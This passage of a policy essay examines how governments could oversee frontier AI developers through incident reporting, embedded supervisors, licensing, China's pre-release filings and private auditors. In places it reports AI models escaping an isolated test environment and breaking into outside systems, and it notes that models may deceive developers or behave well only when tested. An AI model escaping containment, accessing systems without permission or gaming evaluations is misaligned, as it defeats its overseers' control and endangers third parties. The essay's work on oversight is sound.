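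The state laws might not have covered the breach. California's SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could argue that neither the Hugging Face nor the Medicare incident qualified. Legislators had a reason to define incidents narrowly, since officials who receive thousands of trivial reports will overlook the serious ones. But models rarely get into strangers' computer systems without permission, and a regulator could learn from such near misses before anyone is hurt.

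A report also has to reach someone who can use it. Under SB 53, developers report to California's emergency services office, which has no duty to tell a foreign government. A separate duty to notify the victim promptly would have helped Australia more. Ideally, the notice would go to a named contact in each government rather than a public inbox.

### Why Wills wants supervisors

A reporting deadline helps only with events that legislators anticipated. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, legal scholar Peter Wills argues for a more flexible approach called supervision, which gives officials broad powers to gather information and discretion over what to do with it. Bank supervisors are the usual model. Wills says they can read internal documents, interview staff at every level, look at new products before launch and require changes when something worries them, even if they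 don't suspect an offence.

The two powers depend on each other. An official who can ask for anything uses discretion in choosing what to ask for. A company is also more likely to answer candidly if the official can make life harder or easier for it. A supervisor of AI developers could begin by passing good safety practices from one company to another, and later delay a release or require changes to a model if the evidence became alarming. Wills proposes that the legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer submits to supervision.

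Fixed rules work badly when the dangers change faster than the rules. In the previous section's example, a rule named ten tests that a developer had to run. If the developer's engineers discover a danger those tests miss, the rule won't cover it until somebody amends it. A supervisor who attends the engineers' meetings can ask about it the same week. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) similarly argues for close oversight. It recommends that governments start with broad principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, but argues that these work only if officials closely supervise how companies apply them.

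In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills supports supervision only where it could achieve its goal, no other kind of regulation could, and the goal outweighs the dangers of giving officials discretion. The dangers are considerable. Supervisors may grow too deferential to the companies, which can offer them much higher salaries. They may act arbitrarily, block useful products, drift into matters that other regulators handle better, or leave companies unsure how to comply. Supervisors who hold a developer's secrets also become targets for spies.

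The June order against Anthropic is an example of what companies fear from discretion. Wills's supervisors would at least know the company well before they intervened, but they could still treat it unfairly, so a statute would have to require written reasons and allow an appeal.

### What documents, employees and models can reveal

Document requests, such as those the AI Office can make under Article 91, take little effort and leave a written record, but officials have to know what to ask for. No official could have asked in July for the file on the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. Officials also can't read everything a large company produces, so they rely on summaries the company writes.

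Even an honest document can omit the decision that matters. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that a developer decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but does not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would make developers easier to compare, though a company could still make a rushed decision sound respectable. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* takes a simpler technique from a study of the US Federal Reserve. Bank examiners ask managers, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A manager who has to answer in person and take follow-up questions has less time to prepare a polished account.

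Employees can reveal what a company would rather hide, if the law protects them from dismissal. Many of the most important warnings may concern conduct that is legal. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) criticises the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for protecting only people who report a violation of federal law, whom state laws already protect. Senator Chuck Grassley's rival proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover employees who tell a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. SB 53 covers some warnings of this kind, but only when they come from employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on more general laws.

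The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. It could be very useful for learning about a model before release, but European law would probably do little to protect an engineer dismissed in San Francisco for using it. Whistleblowers are also an unreliable source, because officials hear from them only if somebody notices a problem, understands it and is brave enough to speak.

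Officials with direct access to a model don't have to trust the developer's test results, but they need access to the right version. OpenAI ran the July test without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products, so a regulator who tested only the public version would have seen less dangerous behavior. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that officials should see whatever evidence the developer's safety team relies on, including logs, models trained without refusals and the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. Officials would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

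Testing carries risks too. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that the company described as highly isolated, and a government laboratory that ran the same test could have the same accident. Officials should probably do their most sensitive work on the developer's premises, which also avoids making a second copy of the weights that someone could steal. But even with perfect access to a model, officials would have to talk to people or read their plans to learn that managers intend to connect it to the company's network next week.

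### Inspectors at nuclear plants and examiners at banks

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The best-known precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at the power plants they watch. Similarly, in 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight most important US bank holding companies. The teams read daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports and met regularly with everyone from directors to specialists.

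To an inspector, a frontier developer is more like a bank than a nuclear plant. A nuclear inspector can walk through the plant and look at a valve, so most of the value of an inspection comes from being on site. A bank examiner works mainly with records and conversations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, tends to station staff permanently at banks, while British regulators tend not to. Examiners start with the quality of the bank's risk management and look at the underlying data only when a question is important or an answer seems doubtful. A frontier developer's dangerous processes run on computers that an inspector could watch from elsewhere, and the main question is often what managers knew when they made a decision.

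Nuclear inspection had a clear success at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. In 2010 the Commission's inspectors found that the plant was badly prepared for a severe flood, and its operator had to strengthen its defences. When the Missouri River surrounded the plant in June 2011, the vital equipment stayed dry. The old defences might also have held, because the water never reached the highest level the plant had to withstand, but the inspectors had found a serious weakness and pushed the operator to act on it before the flood.

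The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that a regulator can see serious problems inside a firm and still not get them fixed in time. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did not make it fix known problems quickly enough. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Its managers had also changed the assumptions in their risk models, which reduced the measured risk without addressing its cause. The bank was not among the eight that got the most intensive supervision, so a larger team might have seen more. But officials already knew enough to be worried, and they should have forced the bank to improve instead of repeatedly asking it to.

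Inspectors could act more easily on the flood defences because they could compare them with a required water level. Bank supervision relies much more on judgment, and Congress has never specified how safe a bank should be. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta treat the conflict between clear rules and official discretion as one of the basic tensions in economic government. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the lack of agreed safety measures in AI strengthens the case for flexible supervisors. The argument is right about finding problems, since nobody can write a complete list of what to look for, but less convincing about fixing them, because a developer can dispute every request that doesn't rest on an agreed measure. Supervisors of AI companies would need at least a few firm limits on which they could act without a long argument.

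The staffing looks manageable. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six US companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear plants. A team of 20 at each of six companies would take 120 people. That is more than three times the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit in August, but very few for an industry of this size.

### The private inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI

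Two developers have voluntarily started to give outsiders inside access. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

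OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study how AI models behave or what happens inside them. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These agreements go well beyond what any law requires. They give outsiders a chance to learn about problems before a release, when most public evidence is missing. METR showed in its review of Anthropic's risk report that it will criticise a company that gives it access. Anthropic's agreement is probably stronger than OpenAI's on publication, because OpenAI can ask for delays. The importance of a right to redact depends on what the company removes, and Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment are not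 encouraging.

### What a public inspector would need

The biggest difference is that a developer can end a supervision contract, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a contract is least reliable when it is most needed, because a company facing a stop to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. It suggests that investors, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of funding, cover and computing power while legislators write a law. This could put real pressure on a start-up but would probably have less effect on Google, which has its own money and data centres. A law could bind every frontier developer in the country, including those that would never agree to inspection voluntarily.

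A public inspector should also choose what to examine. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, but OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching old records for something it had not known was there. An inspector would need the right to start such a search, question any employee and see incident records as soon as the company creates them, with penalties for anyone who lies or destroys evidence. To compare developers, officials would need the same access at all of them. Bank supervisors learned this after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics blamed them for studying each bank too much in isolation.

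Developers can reasonably redact a public report, because details of a model's weaknesses can help an attacker, but they have no good reason to redact a report to the regulator. Officials with suitable security clearance should receive the full text, and the public version should at least mark where text was removed and give the general reason.

A public inspector also needs to be able to call an official with the legal power to stop a developer that same day. If METR's staff discovered that Anthropic was about to give a dangerous model open internet access, they could warn its managers and later publish what their agreement with the company allows. A public inspector could do much more with the same discovery, but only if such an official existed.

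## Should developers need permission to train or release a model?

Licensing would make it easier for an official to act on an inspector's warning, because training or releasing a model would be illegal until the official permitted it. The developer would first have to show that it meets the standard, and would get no licence if its evidence were inconclusive. Without licensing, a developer can go ahead, and the enforcer must prove afterwards that it broke a rule and will lose in court if the evidence is inconclusive.

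A law could require permission before a developer trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. Officials would have different evidence each time.

| Permission to | What officials can examine | What a refusal could prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | The developer's security, plans and record | Theft of the weights, or a model that nobody is ready to control | Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet |
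| Use internally | Early versions of the model and the access the developer wants to give it | Break-ins by agents, or sabotage inside the company | Developers change models and their access constantly |
| Release | The finished model and its safeguards | Misuse by customers | A theft or accident may already have happened |

When officials decide whether to permit a training run, they are judging the developer. They could refuse a company whose security would not keep out spies, or that has no plan for stopping a run that goes wrong. For internal use, developers would have to get permission each time they increased a model's access, not each time they used it.

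### The case for asking first

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for licensing. A developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and would get one by showing that it complied with a set of safety standards. The paper points out that a licence can prevent harm, whereas fines punish a company afterwards. Its 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim.

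They doubt that a release licence would be enough, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. They suggest that developers might also need a licence to develop models. Its conditions could include protecting against theft, keeping a register of safety incidents and assessing the risks before each new training run.

Licensing research has precedents. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and it must fly under restrictions. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections. In both cases the research itself can hurt people outside the laboratory or airfield, and frontier AI raises the same worry.

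Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk AI, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. The evidence of danger is much stronger now that models have broken into outside systems without anyone asking them to. The inadequacy of lighter rules is harder to show because regulators have barely begun to enforce them.

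The advocacy group ControlAI wants to go much further. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

- a training licence, for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 operations;
- a compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which would have to track their hardware and identify their customers;
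- an application licence, for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they don't significantly increase its capabilities.

The compute licence would cover some fairly small facilities. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can run at 10^17 operations per second. A data centre running at that speed would need more than three years to reach the training threshold. A low threshold makes it harder for a developer to spread a secret training run over many small sites, but it would also cover universities and ordinary businesses that have no plans to train a frontier model.

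ControlAI would also ban some capabilities, whatever the size of the model. AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments, or improve other AI systems. If a developer broke these bans, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. OpenAI would have been in breach in July, when its models escaped from a test. The ban on AI improving AI would outlaw frontier developers' current practice of using each model to help build the next. That would stop part of AI research, and people could support licensing without wanting that.

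*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes phasing in a permission requirement. Companies would first have to notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A separate "release gate" would let regulators demand more tests or better safeguards before a model was released.

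Developers would have a strong incentive to take part, because only those that accepted oversight could accumulate the chips needed for frontier training. To detect secret runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a large data centre. A chip that didn't respond in time might be being used for an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

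Training is in some ways the most convenient stage to control. Frontier runs are expensive, take months and need a lot of planning, and Belfield expected only a few companies to do them, each once or twice a year. But Belfield concedes the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms weakened the link between computing power and capability.

### What makes a drug trial informative

People who favour licensing often ask for an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's method "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next stage.

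The testing and the veto strengthen each other. Drug companies follow the FDA's instructions on how to run a trial because they need its approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because the FDA's standards are higher than their own. They also make most of their money from new drugs, so a company that misleads the agency about one product puts its future products at risk. Frontier developers depend on new models in the same way. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that rich technology companies budget for fines, but would find it harder to plan around a regulator that could keep a product off the market.

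The veto is only as good as the tests, though, and drug trials have several advantages over tests of AI models. A company tests a drug on animals, then on healthy volunteers to check for basic toxicity, and then on patients to see whether it is safe and works. The patients all take the same substance, so researchers can combine their results. Researchers mostly know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them, and these harms are often common enough to show up in a large sample. Trials are also hard to hide, because the FDA, clinics, statisticians and funders all have to know about the drug.

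Carpenter and Ezell find most of these conditions missing or weak in frontier AI. A developer can change a model's behaviour by training it a little more or giving it new tools, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. Nobody can assign good probabilities to a catastrophe that has never happened. Testers look for dangers they have already imagined, as banks did before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also learn to behave well in tests.

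Drugs and AI models also differ in the harm they can do after failing their tests. A drug that fails its trials is usually shelved and harms nobody, but a failed model may still be very useful to the company, which could keep using it internally, or to a thief. A veto over releases therefore protects the public much less from AI than from drugs.

Carpenter and Ezell don't think any of this makes approval regulation impossible. The FDA's powers took decades to grow. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect and remove medicines only once they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962. The science of clinical trials developed over the same period, partly because regulators needed it. Officials could similarly learn from lighter AI rules how to run stricter ones. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours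 approval regulation for frontier models, also recommends that governments complete a list of preparatory steps first.

Officials may not have decades to learn how to regulate AI. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if the worst risks materialise while officials are still learning, the harm may be irreversible. This is a good reason to start with permissions that don't depend on a science of catastrophic risk. Officials can already check whether a developer protects its model weights properly, has finished the tests it promised and can shut a model down.

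### China already reviews models before release

Since August 2023, China has required some AI services to pass a review before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services for the public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the regulator and pass a security assessment before launch, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

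China's filing system handles far more products than any frontier regulator would. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed a filing by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in September and October. Another 955 applications that directly use an already filed model had gone through a simpler local registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 completed filings by the end of 2025, so 497 were added in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

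Officials in Beijing said in February that one-to-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time from four months to two, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Scholars disagree about whether China's registration system amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many companies now merely register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan thinks regulators began to treat registration more like licensing in practice. The official numbers don't settle the question, because the regulator's notice gives the number of completed filings but not the number of refusals.

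The screening criteria are clearer. Officials assess models against a national standard that took effect in November 2025, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first is content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or harm to the national image. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

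A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of those risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and culture, presumably to stop developers from making a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

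The list contains no test for loss of control or for the ability to help make a weapon. Officials could perhaps object to an answer about explosives under the headings of terrorism or national security, but the standard doesn't require anyone to find out what the model can do. Bit Wise's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that an earlier technical document told developers to watch for frontier risks, including self-replication and biological weapons. The draft of the national standard dropped the reference.

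Developers run these tests themselves, and the standard is only a recommendation. But Bit Wise reports that the authorities also test models before launch, and that provincial officials often demand higher scores than the standard does. The draft required a model to refuse more than 95% of the questions it should refuse, and a company that sells compliance services advised developers to reach at least 97%.

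*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that officials could extend this system to more severe risks. They could reuse much of the administration, including the rules on who must file and the arrangements for testing models before launch. The tests would be much harder to adapt. Chinese officials decide which speech is forbidden and can recognise it in an answer, but nobody can write 2,000 questions that would reliably reveal whether a model will escape human control. A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

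*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the Interim Measures also don't cover internal research and use. A Chinese developer can therefore train a dangerous model and use it inside the company without filing under them.

### How many safe models would officials refuse?

Even a fairly good test can lead a regulator to refuse many safe models. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 20 are unsafe, and the test catches 80% of the unsafe models but also fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would refuse 16 unsafe models and 98 safe ones.

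| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe models | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

In the example, officials refuse 114 of the 1,000 models, and 98 of those are safe. The test wrongly flags only 10% of safe models and catches 80% of unsafe ones, but 980 of the models are safe and only 20 are unsafe. If half the models were unsafe, officials using the same test would refuse 450, and only 50 of those would be safe.

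The original test stops 16 unsafe models and holds back 98 safe ones, so it is worth using if the benefit of stopping an unsafe model is more than about six times the loss to society from holding back a safe one. That condition is easily met for a model that could help start a pandemic. It is much harder to meet if officials call a model unsafe because of one narrow jailbreak that gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

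Refusing a safe model does less harm if its developer can provide more evidence and try again, but the developer of an unsafe model could try again too. If an unsafe model had a 20% chance of passing each test, independent of earlier results, it would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8³). Officials should therefore refuse to retest a model until the developer explains what it has changed or why the earlier result was wrong.

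The four unsafe models that pass now have official approval, which creates a different problem. Customers may take fewer precautions with them, and a developer may cite the approval in court if something goes wrong. Regulators could reply that without a licensing requirement, these four would have been released along with the other 16. They can also attach conditions to an approval and withdraw it later.

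Experience with drug regulation suggests that officials should not rely too heavily on checks after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. An AI regulator could make each approval expire unless the developer delivered the promised evidence, but that would not help with a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

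### Delay and the size of the queue

Suppose one developer releases four models in seven weeks and each review takes 45 days, the length of access before release that the Schatz–Warner bill in the US Senate would give officials. The average number of reviews open at once is the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the length of a review:

(4 ÷ 49) × 45 ≈ 3.7

So this developer has between three and four reviews open at any time. Five developers working at the same pace would have about 18 open. If each review needed ten people full-time, the regulator would need more than 180 reviewers, about five times the staff that the AI Office's evaluation unit had in August.

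If the regulator had enough staff, each model would come out 45 days later, but the developer could still release as many per year. The delay would keep growing if the regulator had too few staff. For example, if it could review only two of this developer's models at once, it would finish about two every seven weeks while four arrived, so the backlog would grow by almost two models in that time.

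Some of this delay would be harmful. A new model may find software flaws that defenders need to fix, and a repair to a model's safeguards should not wait 45 days. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can also slow safety research.

Officials could shorten the queue by fully reviewing only models that are significantly more capable than those already approved. ControlAI's automatic approval for minor applications follows the same idea. Developers could also hold a general licence to make routine changes and report them afterwards. They would be tempted to describe every change as routine, so officials would have to check a sample of the reports and punish false descriptions.

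Licensing may also protect the biggest companies from competition. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines this risk in OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law. Khan describes compulsory audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up would meet just as it reached the frontier. Established companies can also influence the requirements. The organisations that drafted China's standard include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud.

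If licensing applied only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, the fees would hardly matter, but the wait might. Google could keep selling its existing products for 45 days, while a start-up with a single model might have nothing else to sell. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies and support for smaller developers. Giving a company's first model priority in the queue might help more, and officials would not have to lower the safety standard.

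### Who might abuse a power to refuse?

An official who can refuse a licence can also use that power for political ends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an AI licensing agency to punish companies that politicians dislike. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) suggests that the danger is particularly great because AI systems produce speech. China's standard shows how closely a government can tie a model's release approval to what the model may say about that government.

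But Londoño thinks the informal American process behind the June 2026 export controls was in some ways worse than formal licensing. An agency set up by Congress would have powers defined in law, and it would have to give public reasons for its decisions and allow appeals.

Governments that want to stop a model will probably find some legal tool to do it, so rejecting a licensing law does not keep politics out of release decisions. A licensing law could limit political abuse by listing the grounds for refusing a permit and excluding the political content of a model's outputs from that list. This would work only if courts enforced the limits quickly, because a developer can lose its market while it waits for a judgment.

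### When the deadline passes

Legislators can reassure developers by giving the reviewer a deadline, but they then have to decide what happens if the reviewer misses it. Khan explains that OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate a frontier model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement constrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

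Suppose officials do have a veto, but it lapses after 45 days. Five developers each submit four models in seven weeks, and the regulator has enough staff to review only ten in that time. The other ten are released without review, even though the law nominally applies to every model. A legislature could weaken the law further by cutting the regulator's budget, and developers could submit several models together when they knew officials were busy.

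A lapse also shifts the burden of proof back to officials, because the developer only has to wait 45 days instead of persuading anyone that its model is safe. If a developer supplies incomplete evidence, officials spend part of that time asking for the rest. The 45-day period should therefore start only when the evidence is complete, and it should pause while the developer answers questions.

Under the opposite rule, where silence means refusal, an understaffed or hostile agency could keep a good model off the market indefinitely without giving a reason. The developer would have no decision to challenge, although US courts can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably.

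Legislators could make the effect of a missed review deadline depend on the model's capability. If the model was no more capable than ones officials had already approved, the developer could release it with the same safeguards. A more capable model would have to wait for a decision, though the developer could ask a court to set a date for that decision. Understaffed officials would then have good reason to review the most capable models first.

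## Can private auditors do the checking?

A government that can't hire enough reviewers can require developers to pay private firms to do much of the work. Few public pay scales can match what frontier developers offer people who know how to break a model's safeguards, but private auditors can charge enough to pay such people, and can grow with demand. Aviation gives an idea of the labour involved. In 2019 the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that if the agency stopped delegating certification work to manufacturers, it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

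Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-wrote the main federal audit proposals. Her office argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). That is plausible for inventing tests, but less so for deciding how much risk the public should bear.

### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

The idea began as a more ambitious proposal. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments leave the detailed rules to private regulators. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private firms to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms. The firms would write the rules, inspect their clients and compete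 to find cheaper, smarter ways of doing both. The government would revoke a firm's licence if its clients missed the target.

The scheme depends on that threat because developers will prefer a lenient regulator. Officials can carry out the threat for self-driving cars because they can count crashes. For frontier AI, they would have to judge a private regulator by its methods, because the catastrophes it is meant to prevent haven't happened. Judging those methods takes much of the expertise that officials hoped to get from private regulators.

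US legislators have kept the licence but given the private firms less power. An independent verification organisation audits developers and recommends fixes, but does not write binding rules. Fathom, an advocacy group, wants a competitive market of such verifiers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Virginia passed a law this year to study the idea, though earlier versions of the bill would have set up a licensing system.

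### What the federal bills and Illinois require

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published the draft Great American AI Act in June. In July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a revised version of the draft's frontier AI provisions, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill splits the checking into two parts. On 19 November, Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a further update. Its full text is still to come, so the details may change.

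| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large frontier developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who licenses the auditor | CAISI | Nobody | A new under secretary of commerce |
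| Main question | Does the developer obey the Act, and are its precautions adequate? | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the developer's precautions adequate? |
| Frequency | Every six months | Every year | At least every six months |

In all three cases the developer hires the auditor. For the compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act forbids either firm from holding a financial interest in the other, and forbids the developer from making payment depend on the result. Although verification is the more important check, the section on it has no such bans and leaves conflicts of interest to the under secretary's regulations. The duty to hire a verifier also begins only a year after the under secretary licenses one with capacity to take on the work, so the under secretary could postpone it indefinitely by licensing nobody.

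Illinois's SB 315 also makes large developers hire outside auditors, but nobody licenses these auditors. According to Bullock, audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the law gives the state no explicit power to write rules defining this phrase. Hardly any generally accepted standards exist for auditing a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit requirement has very similar wording and the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also criticizes OpenAI's blueprint because its audits rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

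A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine internal use as well as releases. It would then decide whether the developer's precautions are "acceptable". According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the June draft would have had CAISI set that standard with the White House science office and security agencies. The July bill itself defines precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

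This test is strange because it ignores whether the developer could have made the model safer. Suppose a model will probably bring $500 billion of benefits and has a 5% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $250 billion, so the model passes, even if the developer declined to spend $1 billion to remove most of the danger. A better definition would also require any further precaution that is worth its cost. As written, the bill requires a private firm to weigh the value of future cures against possible deaths, which is hardly a technical question.

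### When the auditor finds a defect

Bullock objects that under the June draft a developer could hire its auditor, hand over its records and then do nothing meaningful about the findings. The FRONTIER Act fixes this for the worst cases by requiring a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then restrict the model.

For lesser defects, the process is mostly correspondence. The verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the final version before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier has another seven to say whether they are adequate. A developer that ignores these deadlines or misrepresents what it is doing faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't clearly penalise a developer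 that honestly replies that it plans to do very little.

The under secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow", and a developer facing an expensive repair would probably argue in court that "corrective action" refers to the auditor's own failings.

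### Why auditors go easy on their clients

The main objection to all of these schemes is that auditors compete for clients by being lenient. Bullock expects Illinois's auditors to compete to cause their customers the least hassle. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result does not prevent this, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire another auditor the next year.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $20 million in profit from a developer over several years, and an honest but harsh report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to leave. That report costs the auditor $6 million on average. If an auditor caught being lenient loses a licence worth $60 million, leniency is more profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. The temptation is stronger when there are few possible clients, since losing one may mean losing a large part of the business.

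An auditor also has a reputation to protect. A developer that wants to reassure customers or investors gains little from a report nobody believes, and METR has criticised Anthropic despite depending on it for access. Reputation works best as a check when auditors' mistakes come to light, and it works only if readers can tell a thorough audit from a narrow one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord's auditor pledge doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires, so a firm could assess controls it had helped to design. The criticism is sound, though Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

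The FRONTIER Act is meant to make it safer for auditors to be strict, and it gives them good reason to put any doubts in writing. The under secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did not make.

But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would audit a frontier developer if one mistake could make them liable for billions of dollars. This much protection, though, leaves a careless auditor with little to lose except its licence. And if only two or three firms can do the work, officials may hesitate to take a licence away.

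### Gujarat's experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on whether governments can fix this conflict comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year randomised trial they ran with the regulator on 473 plants.

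In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the trial changed several things together:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys and drains again soon afterwards;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings had proved more accurate earned more.

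Under the old system, auditors failed to report most violations. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit.

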